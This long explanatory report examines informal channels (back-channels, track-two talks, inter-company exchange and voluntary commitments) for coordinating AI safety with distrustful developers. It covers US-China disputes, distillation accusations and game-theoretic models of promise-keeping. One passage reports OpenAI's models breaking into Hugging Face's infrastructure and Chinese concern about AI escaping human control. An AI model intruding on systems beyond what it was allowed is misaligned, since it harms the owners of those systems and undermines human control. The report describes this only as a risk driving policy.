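# Informal and non-binding channels for coordinating safety practice with AI developers that distrust outside parties

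## What informal channels are, and why some developers refuse anything firmer

Informal coordination on AI safety is the attempt to get AI developers to adopt common safety practices without a law, contract or treaty that compels them. A developer is a company or institute that trains advanced AI models. Its safety practice is what it does to find and limit the dangers of those models: testing them before release, monitoring how people use them, reporting incidents, and protecting the model weights (the learned numbers that would let anyone who copied them run the model). An outside party is anyone beyond the developer who wants to change that practice, whether a government, a rival company, an evaluator, a researcher or a campaign group.

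Outside parties normally use enforceable agreements or rules. A contract binds two sides who agreed to it, and a court will award damages if one of them breaks it. Regulation binds a company whether it agreed or not, and the regulator can fine it. A treaty binds states, which must then bind their own companies. All three depend on an authority that the developer accepts or cannot escape, and that authority is often missing across a border. American agencies cannot order DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, to run a safety test, and Chinese ministries cannot order one from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Without such an authority, outside parties are left with non-binding arrangements, which create no legal duty to comply.

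One of the four informal channels is the back-channel, a private way to exchange messages between parties who cannot or will not deal with each other openly. The classic case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Robert Kennedy and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, discussed a withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey that the US government would not offer in public.

Unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call track two, consists of organised talks between experts, former officials or company staff who do not represent a government. The 2023 Geneva meetings between American developers and Chinese experts were track two. Talks that some serving officials also attend are usually called track 1.5, and talks between government representatives are track one.

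Private exchange between companies is narrower and more technical. Staff at rival developers tell one another about an attack or a failed safeguard, within the limits antitrust law sets on agreements between competitors. A voluntary commitment is a promise about safety practice that a developer publishes without being legally required to.

| Channel | Who takes part | Who knows of it | What it produces | What backs it |
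|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-channel | One or two trusted people on each side | They and their principals | A warning, an offer, a reading of intentions | The go-betweens' standing |
| Unofficial dialogue | Experts, former officials, company staff | Participants and sponsors; the public if they issue a statement | Shared terms, draft proposals, personal contacts | Reputation within the group |
| Private exchange between companies | Safety and security staff of rivals | The companies involved | Alerts, test results, methods | Reciprocity |
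| Voluntary commitment | The developer, sometimes with co-signers | Everyone | A published text | Public embarrassment, staff, customers and investors |

Nothing in the last column is a penalty a court would impose for the broken promise itself. An outside party accepts that weakness because the developer has refused the stronger options, and knowing why helps a great deal.

### Suspicion that safety is a way to hold rivals back

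The best-documented recent case began on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Arab 48's *مهندس في "ديب سيك" يحذر من احتكار الذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدم* (2026), he wanted developers to slow the growth of capabilities at certain stages rather than halt it, with a larger role for independent evaluators, common safety standards among companies and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of foreign data centres. Chinese developers were therefore invited to cooperate in the same essay that called for containing China.

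The closest thing to a reply from a developer itself was a WeChat post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek. He wrote that he wanted the most advanced AI to reach every user "open and cheap" and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make that happen, according to ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026). He compared concentrated control to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. NDTV Profit, relaying Nikkei Asia, presented the post as a rejection of pacing. But the passages ABC Color quoted are about who will own the technology and what it will cost, concerns that a promise of better testing would not address.

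Liu also spoke for himself. Arab 48 pointed out that DeepSeek had not adopted his view or taken a public position on the slowdown. The nearest thing to a company statement comes from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he told investors DeepSeek will probably keep its most advanced models open-source, in a meeting whose transcript the Chinese outlet Yicai obtained. That is a business strategy, and it leaves open whether DeepSeek would report an incident or give an evaluator access.

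The Chinese state was much more vocal. The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of fearmongering. The sharpest criticism came in an editorial in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, which likened the three Americans' coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the editorial alleged that the aims were to blunt China's advance, win friendly policy at home, and keep investors keen on American AI.

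Reporters at the Global Times, another state-run paper, tried to support the charge with facts in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). They noted that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion in a share offering, and that the company had signed enormous computing contracts, including more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Their analysts added a long-standing economic argument that incumbents can absorb the cost of audits and testing more easily than latecomers, so a safety rule can protect whoever is already ahead. The reporters quoted several academics and think-tank researchers but no one from a Chinese developer.

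The timing of a share offering proves little about motive, but the request for chip controls gives better grounds for suspicion. Amodei made it openly while the American president was saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reported. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that the people asking it to slow down also want it to lose. Yet Chinese experts see the underlying danger too. On September 14, the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body released an updated safety framework whose drafters saw AI tending towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. That was also Amodei's central worry. The editorial itself called for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", so the disagreement is largely over who sets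 the terms.

### Disagreement about the risk itself

Some of the refusal would remain even if the parties trusted each other. In *China is scared of AI*, a New York Times essay, Chan (2026) argued that Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement but believe runaway progress is still far off, partly because they have less computing power. Chinese policymakers seem to Chan to share that outlook. Their rules deal mostly with political content, deepfakes, child safety and psychological dependence on chatbots. A developer that holds these views has no reason to make sacrifices to guard against an emergency it does not expect soon, and if it trails the leaders it has a good reason to speed up. Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month around the time of Amodei's essay, according to a count that NDTV Profit relayed.

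The same disagreement came up at a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, after Amodei and Altman each published further essays. Kanchwala (2026), drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gao Wen told the audience "development is paramount". Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted the pace set by evidence and market forces rather than by powerful figures with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and steady innovation coexist.

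The headline on that report used the phrase "Chinese leaders", which is misleading if a reader takes it to mean the heads of AI companies. Gao runs a laboratory, Gong is a policy scholar, and the moderator, Xue Lan, is a dean at Tsinghua University. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore hosted the event. 谢 (2026), in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, covered the opening day for the state news agency Xinhua. The article didn't mention the slowdown and instead reported on officials and university heads who recommended Hong Kong as a meeting place for global AI governance.

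The speakers also accepted more than the headline suggests. Gong urged mandatory incident reporting and wanted Beijing and Washington to agree on what counts as an AI accident, so that a notification mechanism they had announced in September could start working. Kanchwala noted that the mechanism's status was unclear by December. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with Chan's description of the problem as distant.

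Chan saw official Chinese opinion moving on two risks. One was cyberattack, after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had much stronger hacking abilities. The other was AI escaping human control, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI infrastructure company Hugging Face in July. Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference that month that AI must always remain under human control, though he also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" (Global Times, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, 2026). An outside party that opens with human extinction therefore starts with the risk on which there is least agreement.

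### Fear of losing secrets

A developer may agree about the danger, trust the motives of the person asking, and still refuse to let anyone inspect its model. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial US-China talks, reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations or joint red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) would turn into intelligence collection against Chinese companies. A serious check on an advanced model may need its training data, weights and code. In that climate, a proposal for "white-box" inspection, with access to a model's internals, would be unacceptable. "Black-box" arrangements, which leave the internals closed, avoid that objection but are hard to verify. This is one participant's account of fears among experts and policy analysts, and it does not record any particular company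 refusing a particular test.

The reluctance extends beyond Chinese developers. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were following their own government's protectionism. Chen and Li do not give Anthropic's reasons, so the case shows only that a developer that campaigns for outside evaluation may still turn away a foreign government's evaluators.

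American developers say they have already lost secrets through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The technique is ordinary and often legitimate, but they accuse Chinese companies of using false accounts to distill American models without permission. Just Security traced the suspicion to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

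Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In a September report, it raised the number to more than 151 million between May and July, according to WDEZ. The two periods overlap, so the totals should not be added. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Four weeks later, The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that new models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The three companies did not immediately comment, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

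The U.S. government backed the companies' accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered the White House's allegations in April. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (list reproduced by MeriTalk). The agencies claimed that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy (quoted by CyberScoop).

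Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the counts come from the companies that consider themselves robbed, and only those companies hold the data needed to attribute an account to a laboratory. Researchers interviewed in July for Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) saw no evidence for the claims about that model, though they spoke before the September figures appeared. Moonshot had denied an earlier accusation, and the evidence behind the October report remained unpublished, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). China's commerce ministry, responding on the companies' behalf, called the charges groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint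 with the company's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training, a comparison that makes the charge of a double standard more convincing.

Even if every figure is right, copying a rival's outputs is weak evidence about whether a company would keep a promise on biological-weapons testing. But an American developer has good reason not to give a detailed description of how a safeguard works to a counterpart that may be running thousands of false accounts.

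Each side also doubts that the other is serious. Geopolitechs reported that after the May 2024 talks in Geneva, the only official US-China talks on AI before 2026, some Americans complained privately that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials who did not engage with the risks of advanced models. Chinese observers think Congress or a later administration could overturn whatever an American president agrees to, and then treat any concessions China made as evidence against it.

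### Liability, and distrust of the regulator

Two Western refusals from 2025 had nothing to do with China. That July, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It falls between informal and firm, because signing is voluntary but the code explains how to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes anyway. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way.

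Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He also said Europe was on the wrong path and would throttle the development of advanced models there. The objection about legal uncertainty concerns liability. Once a company signs a loosely worded text, a regulator or a plaintiff can hold it to readings it never expected. Kaplan's other objections express distrust of the regulator's judgement, which more precise drafting would not remove.

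xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It declared its support for AI safety, called other parts of the Act and the code profoundly harmful to innovation, and objected to the copyright provisions as overreach. A safety campaigner might have expected the opposite choice, since the safety chapter asks the most of developers of the largest models. Copyright, however, is where the lawsuits are, and the Anthropic settlement gives an idea of the sums.

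When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, xAI had signed only that chapter and Meta had signed nothing. Both companies were still bound by the Act, and the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026. Both also signed the White House Accord of September 2026, which is voluntary and has no legal force, so neither company objects to every published promise on safety. They seem to care more about who wrote the text and what could follow in court, though a company may also find it harder to refuse the president of its own country.

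### Working out which distrust is in play

Each kind of distrust closes off particular people and particular requests. The table sets out what the cases above imply.

| Kind of distrust | Outside parties it rules out | Requests it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as a way to hold rivals back | Leading rivals and their governments, above all those that also lobby for export controls | Slowing down, limits on computing power, rules that freeze the present ranking |
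| Disagreement about the risk | Nobody in particular, though advocates of the disputed scenario start badly | Costly steps that only the disputed risk would justify |
| Fear of losing secrets | Foreign governments and their testing institutes; rivals; evaluators close to either | Weights, training data, source code, white-box testing, details of safeguards |
| Fear of liability | Regulators, and anyone whom a court could order to hand over notes | Signed texts with vague duties, written admissions, terms that touch live lawsuits |
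| Distrust of the regulator | That regulator, and bodies that it funds or directs | Codes that it drafted, reports that go to it |

A developer may have several of these reasons at once, and the one it gives in public may not be the main one. An outside party can learn more by changing one part of its approach at a time. If a company turns down a request from a government institute but accepts the same request from a university, the obstacle was the institute. If it turns down everyone, the obstacle is probably the request itself, not who makes it. If it will discuss a subject at length but sign nothing, the objection more likely comes from its lawyers than its engineers.

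With Chinese developers, an outside party first has to find out what the company itself thinks. Almost all the public evidence about their reasons comes from ministries, state newspapers and academics. An outside party that mistakes the commerce ministry's position for DeepSeek's may prepare answers to objections the company never made, and miss the one its engineer did make, about who will have access and at what price.

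## When a promise nobody can enforce changes what a developer does

Talks with a distrustful developer may end in a promise, such as to spend six weeks before each major release testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. No court will enforce this promise, and the developer loses sales during those six weeks while rivals release their own models. It may still keep its word, for reasons that have little to do with law.

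One way an unenforceable promise can change what a developer does is by reassuring it that its rivals will do the same. Some developers would gladly test if their rivals did, and fear only that they will wait while their rivals don't. Where the parties mainly want to match each other, a shared expectation can be enough to produce compliance, as Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue in *International Soft Law*.

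A developer may also keep an unenforceable promise to protect its reputation. The political scientist Charles Lipson, in a 1991 essay that Simmons and Steinberg (2006) reprinted in *International Law and International Relations*, treats reputation as a bond that a government forfeits when it breaks its word. The bond works if the immediate gain from cheating is smaller than the value of the future dealings the government would lose. Often the gain is larger, because some breaches go unseen and others look excusable when the terms were vague or circumstances changed. Some parties also have little reputation to lose, or little use for one. Lipson found that governments in the nineteenth century tended to settle old defaults when they wanted new loans. By the same logic, a developer should care most about keeping its word when it is about to ask for something, such as a large customer's trust.

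A promise can also change arguments inside the company. A safety team that wants six more weeks usually has to set a forecast of harm against a sales target. After a public promise, it can also point to a text the chief executive approved, but this helps only if the text covers the decision in dispute. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one on red-teaming. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not specify whether senior managers had to see the results before deciding on a release.

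Secrecy makes the problem worse. Early in the Cold War, West European governments quietly agreed to join an American embargo on exports to the Soviet bloc. According to Lipson, Congress never learned of their cooperation and passed a law to cut off aid to allies that did not help. A deal between two chief executives could go wrong in the same way if the people who schedule releases do not know about it. This effect on staff is an inference from how organisations work, and none of these writers measured it inside an AI company.

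Finally, other companies may copy the promise. Within a week of the White House announcement, four of the seven signatories (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had founded the Frontier Model Forum, through which companies share safety practices. Ee and O'Brien thought the forum made the commitments more credible. But the founders had probably been planning it before the announcement, and the other three signatories were not founders. Lipson adds that informal agreements set weak precedents because fewer people see them. A developer that fears setting a precedent for inspections may like them for that reason.

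Binding law makes a promise more credible, as Ku and Diehl (2009) note in *International Law*. Looser arrangements are easier to reach, cope better with uncertainty, require states to give up less sovereignty and make compromise easier, as Abbott and Snidal (2000) explain in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*. Adding a modest penalty to a looser arrangement to make it more credible could backfire. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from private contracts that coercive sanctions crowd out the parties' own efforts to keep a bargain going, and suggest that the same may happen with international agreements.

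A developer may keep a promise that made no difference to its behavior. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. To tell when a promise makes a difference, one has to compare what a developer would do with and without it.

### Two developers and a costly test

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, must each decide whether to run the six-week test. Neither sees the other's choice until later. The table lists A's payoff, then B's, in arbitrary units.

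| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both test. A developer that tests alone does worst, because it loses six weeks and still faces the danger from its rival's untested model.

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B testing. If A tests, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so it expects 4*p*. If A skips, it expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Testing is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. A developer that puts the chance at one half will skip, even though it would prefer that both tested. If a conversation raises its estimate to three quarters, it will test, even though nobody has paid or threatened either developer.

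Economists call this cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by sending the message, nobody is bound by it, and the listener cannot check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests of whether a listener should believe such a message. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. B's promise passes this test, because if A believes it and tests, B gets 4 from testing and only 3 from skipping. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. B's promise fails this test, because even if B has decided to skip, it would rather A tested, since B then gets 3 instead of 2.

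The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from this failure that talk achieves nothing in such a game. Farrell and Rabin took his argument seriously but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. In the example they discuss, two hunters choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and rabbits. The payoffs are harsher than those above, because a hunter should go for the stag only if at least seven-eighths sure that the other will too. Antitrust authorities also treat talk as powerful. They object when rival firms merely discuss prices, and Farrell and Rabin report that experiments generally support their concern. So credible talk can suffice in the testing example, but the listener needs reason to think the speaker has not already decided to skip.

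Now raise the payoff from skipping alone from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release will win a large contract. Skipping is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Testing would pay only if 4*p* were greater than 2 + 3*p*, which would require *p* to exceed 2. No probability can. A developer does better by skipping whatever it believes about its rival, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round talk cannot solve it. (Real people cooperate in it more often than the theory predicts, as Farrell and Rabin acknowledge, but a company with a release date is a poor candidate for that sort of generosity.)

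The same tests apply to developers' factual claims. If a leading company tells a rival that a new capability is too dangerous to pursue, it gains from being believed whether or not the danger is real, because the rival slows down. Chinese commentators voiced this kind of suspicion about Amodei's essay. A warning that criminals are exploiting a flaw in software both companies use is easier to believe, since the sender gains little by making it up. Farrell and Rabin describe a model by Crawford and Sobel that covers an intermediate case, in which a speaker wants to exaggerate somewhat but not wildly. Precise claims then lose credibility, but a listener might still believe a rough one, such as "this is serious", while ignoring the figure that comes with it.

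### Repetition, and the cost of noticing late

Developers release models repeatedly, so one that breaks a promise today can lose the others' cooperation later. Suppose developers A and B both promise to test, and each will stop testing for good if it catches the other skipping. Let *w* be the value a developer places today on a benefit worth 1 in the next round. *w* is lower if the developer is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

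Keeping the promise brings 4 in every round, which is worth 4/(1 − *w*) in total. Breaking it brings 5 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the promise is worth at least as much as breaking it if 4/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying through by (1 − *w*) gives 4 ≥ 5 − 3*w*, so *w* must be at least 1/3, which even a rather impatient developer could meet.

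But this assumes that A learns of the breach before the next round. If A needs four rounds to notice, B collects 5 four times before its payoff drops to 2. The condition becomes 4 ≥ 5 − 3*w*⁴, so *w*⁴ must be at least 1/3 and *w* at least about 0.76.

The general rule uses four quantities. *T* is the payoff from skipping while the other tests, *R* the payoff when both test, *P* the payoff when both skip, and *k* the number of rounds a cheat enjoys before the other side responds. Per round, on average, cheating is worth *T*(1 − *w*ᵏ) + *P* *w*ᵏ, and honesty is worth *R*. The promise holds when

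*w*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

The right-hand side is the gain from cheating relative to everything the cheater stands to lose once the other side responds. On the left, *w*ᵏ is the weight the developer gives today to a loss *k* rounds away. As *k* grows, this weight shrinks towards zero, so the punishment barely counts against the immediate gain.

| Rounds before the other side responds | Minimum weight if skipping alone pays 5 | Minimum weight if skipping alone pays 8 |
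|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The time it takes to discover a breach matters more than the number of rounds. If discovery still takes a year, splitting one large promise into twelve monthly ones makes a developer no safer. The developer gives more weight to the next round because it comes sooner, but more rounds pass before anyone notices a breach, and the two effects cancel.

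Detection may also depend on chance. If a cheat has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered in each round, *w* must be at least 0.83 with the payoffs above. A developer cannot reliably infer cheating from its own results, because the payoffs are averages over many possible outcomes, and a rival that skipped the test may release a model that harms nobody for years.

Permanent retaliation makes the arithmetic simple but is dangerous when mistakes are common. Lipson, drawing on work by Downs and Rocke, warns that a state may punish a violation that never happened and set off a spiral of retaliation. Real violations may not be deliberate, either. Chayes and Chayes, also in Simmons and Steinberg, argue that states very often depart from treaties without having calculated that they would benefit. A developer could likewise break its promise because its testing team ran out of time. If A retaliates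 by stopping its own testing for only one round, the promise can still hold, but B's weight on the next round must be at least 1/2 instead of 1/3.

A punishes B by stopping its own testing too, which makes both models more dangerous. If A has its own reasons to test, B won't believe the threat. A would do better to threaten to withdraw something it could withhold without endangering anyone, such as early warnings about attacks.

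### Where real developers differ from the model

There are more than two developers. Suppose joint testing is worth 4 only if everyone tests. In the original example, where skipping alone is worth 3, each developer must be two-thirds sure that *all* the others will test. With five developers acting independently, it must be about 90% sure of each one. Retaliation is also less precise, because a developer that stops testing to punish one cheat also hurts the three that kept their word.

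The race may also end. If both developers know which release will be the last, no retaliation can follow it, so both skip in that round. Neither then has anything to lose by skipping in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end is less destructive but still harmful. For a developer that would put a weight of 0.9 on a certain next round, a one-in-five chance that each round is the last lowers that weight to 0.72. That is ample if rivals notice a breach at once, but slightly too low if they take four rounds to notice.

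A safety promise is most fragile when a developer thinks it is about to win or lose everything, and developers that expect AI systems to begin improving themselves may see the coming releases that way. Lipson found the same weakness in alliances. States sign them with war in mind, but when war threatens, the present matters so much more than the future that reputation counts for little. Arms negotiators responded to a changing balance of advantage by limiting treaties to known weapons for a fixed number of years, so that each side could see at every point what it gained by complying. A promise about the next two releases could work the same way.

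A company that trails may also gain more from skipping, since a quick release is its chance to catch up. If its payoff from skipping alone is 8 and detection takes four rounds, it needs a weight of 0.90, while the leader needs only 0.76. The promise fails unless both meet their own condition, so an arrangement that looks sound to a leader in San Francisco may look foolish to a trailing company in Hangzhou.

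Two developers that both want a common test may still disagree about which one, because each prefers the version its own staff designed. Talk can help, but Farrell (1987) showed in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* that it cannot bring complete coordination when interests conflict even slightly. Farrell and Rabin report that in experiments on a somewhat similar game, players coordinated much better when only one side spoke than when both did. This suggests letting one party propose a draft, though a distrustful developer may care a great deal about which party that is.

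Disagreement about the risk is a harder problem than any of these. Suppose B thinks the danger is remote and values joint testing at 2.5 instead of 4, while skipping alone is still worth 3 to it. In a single round, B will now skip even if it is certain that A will test. Repetition could still give B a reason to keep a promise to test, if it gives future rounds a weight of at least 1/2. But if B values joint testing below 2, it prefers that nobody tests, and no assurance about A's behaviour will change its mind. Persuading B would then take a different request or some separate benefit.

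### Starting from distrust

When words are not enough, a party can do something expensive to show that it is sincere. Economists call this a costly signal, and it works only if a bluffer would find it too expensive to copy. Spending a lot of money doesn't guarantee that. Suppose A cannot tell whether B would get 3 or 5 by skipping tests while A runs them. If the answer is 3, B gains 2 by being believed, because both developers then test (4) instead of skipping (2). If the answer is 5, B plans to cheat and gains 3 by being believed (5 instead of 2). The bluffer would therefore pay more to be believed than the sincere developer would.

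A signal is useful only if sending it hurts a bluffer more than a sincere developer. If an outside tester sees the results, a sincere developer might lose 1 unit in time, while a bluffer might lose 4 because the tester would expose it. The sincere developer would accept the tester and the bluffer would refuse. But a sincere developer that fears for its secrets may lose more than 2, which is enough to make it refuse as well, so its refusal is poor evidence of bad faith.

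Governments have also held to unpopular decisions to build credibility. In the late 1970s, the Carter administration supported deploying neutron weapons in Europe, then opposed it after allied leaders had defended the plan and suffered some political damage. It later proposed new missiles for Europe and held to that decision despite growing protests. Lipson calls this an investment in reputation. He also quotes a historian's judgement that the perceived political need overwhelmed doubts about whether the weapons were necessary, so a convincing signal can still be bad policy.

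In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a gentler way to begin. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule, and invites the other to reciprocate but does not require it. If the other side reciprocates, the next step is larger. The first side always keeps enough in reserve to survive a betrayal. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed that summer, but by a count that Lipson cites, negotiators had worked on it for eight years, so the announcement only partly explains the treaty.

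*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory organised, argues that voluntary measures can draw in reluctant parties and can start small where trust is low. It also points out that safety research is partly separate from performance research, so companies can share some of their safety work without giving away their performance work. The workshop did not test these proposals, and the paper notes that such measures are easy to discard.

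Small steps are useful because they let each side learn about the other at a tolerable risk. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is sincere. A sincere B would keep a minor promise 95% of the time, and an insincere B would keep it half the time. After B keeps one such promise, A should put the chance that B is sincere at about 66%. After two, it should be about 78%. But if the promise is so trivial that an insincere B would also keep it 95% of the time, A learns nothing. The promise has to be small enough for A to survive B breaking it, and inconvenient enough that an insincere B would sometimes break it.

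### Questions to answer before opening a channel

- What would the developer do about this risk if nobody approached it? If it would run the test anyway, the channel is better spent on another request.
- If it were certain that its rivals would test, would it test too? A yes means that reassurance may be enough. A no means that the promise will need repetition, and somebody who can notice a breach.
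- How many months would pass between a skipped test and the day an outsider found out, and how many models would the developer release in that time?
- What would the other parties then withdraw, and would they really do it if that hurt them as well?
- Does the developer expect the race to be over before any response could hurt it?
- Which other companies have to make the same promise before this one can afford to keep it?
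- Who inside the company will know about the promise, and will any of them be in the room when it decides on a release?
- What could a sincere developer do this month that a bluffer would avoid, without handing over anything it fears losing?
- If the first promise fails, what will the outside party have lost?

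## Choosing what to ask for and what can safely be shared

Suppose an American safety team explains to engineers at a company in Hangzhou how it tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The Chinese company may start running better tests. Its engineers may also learn how to get more out of their own model, and may guess what the American company's next model can do. These benefits and risks depend largely on the subject the two sides choose before they meet.

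For each request, an outside party has to weigh the safety it would gain against the capability or secrets that would change hands, and judge how much the two sides must trust each other before the exchange can start. The most valuable requests often involve sharing more sensitive information and require more trust, because the knowledge that would most improve a rival's testing tends to be detailed, recent and private.

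### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers faced this trade-off before AI developers did. A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code. The soldiers who guard the weapon receive the code only when their national leaders decide to use the weapon, so a rogue officer or a thief could take the weapon but not set it off. American leaders had good reason to want such locks on Soviet weapons too, since a rogue Soviet officer might have aimed one at an American city.

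In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, this was possible because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

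Their account draws on *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Every nuclear power is safer if its rivals' weapons are hard to steal or misuse, so Ding asked more generally why nuclear powers have sometimes shared the technology that helps with this and sometimes withheld it. He compared four U.S. decisions about whether to share: with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, with Russia and China after the Cold War, and with Pakistan around the turn of the century. The United States helped the Soviet Union and later Russia, but did not give China or Pakistan its more advanced locks.

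Hostility alone doesn't explain this pattern well. The Americans shared the idea of the lock with the Soviets around the time the two countries nearly went to war over Cuba, while American relations with China in the 1990s were much calmer. Ding argues that the complexity of the technology matters.

One country could share the idea of an early nuclear weapon lock with another without revealing how its weapons worked. Once Soviet engineers knew that a weapon could depend on a code held elsewhere, they could design their own version without an American describing a warhead to them. Later locks were integrated into the weapon's inner workings, so an engineer could hardly explain the lock without revealing part of the weapon's design. Written instructions would also have left out much of the necessary skill, which scholars call tacit knowledge and which engineers learn by working beside people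 who already have it.

Help with a complex device therefore needs scientists who have dealt with each other for years. They have to know what the other side lacks, which questions are off limits, and whether a request for more detail is innocent. American and Soviet scientists had worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests before the Soviet Union collapsed, so the two countries' weapons laboratories had existing relationships to build on in the 1990s. American ties with Chinese and Pakistani weapons scientists were weaker. Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations, though, and the United States was the potential donor in all of them.

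Some contact with Chinese experts did follow. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes work between a Stanford University centre and Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020, which also grew out of long relationships between scientists. One of its main subjects was protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism, a threat both countries face from third parties. A related unofficial dialogue has met several times since 2018. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that co-hosted the July 2026 meeting near Beijing, reports that it went ahead even though strategic competition had derailed official work on nuclear security. Such meetings keep experts acquainted, but they are not evidence that either side has passed on a complex technology.

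RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of the locks to AI. It advises starting expert contact early, because later cooperation may depend on it, and taking care that help with safety does not also advance Chinese capabilities. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss incident reporting or risk management procedures instead.

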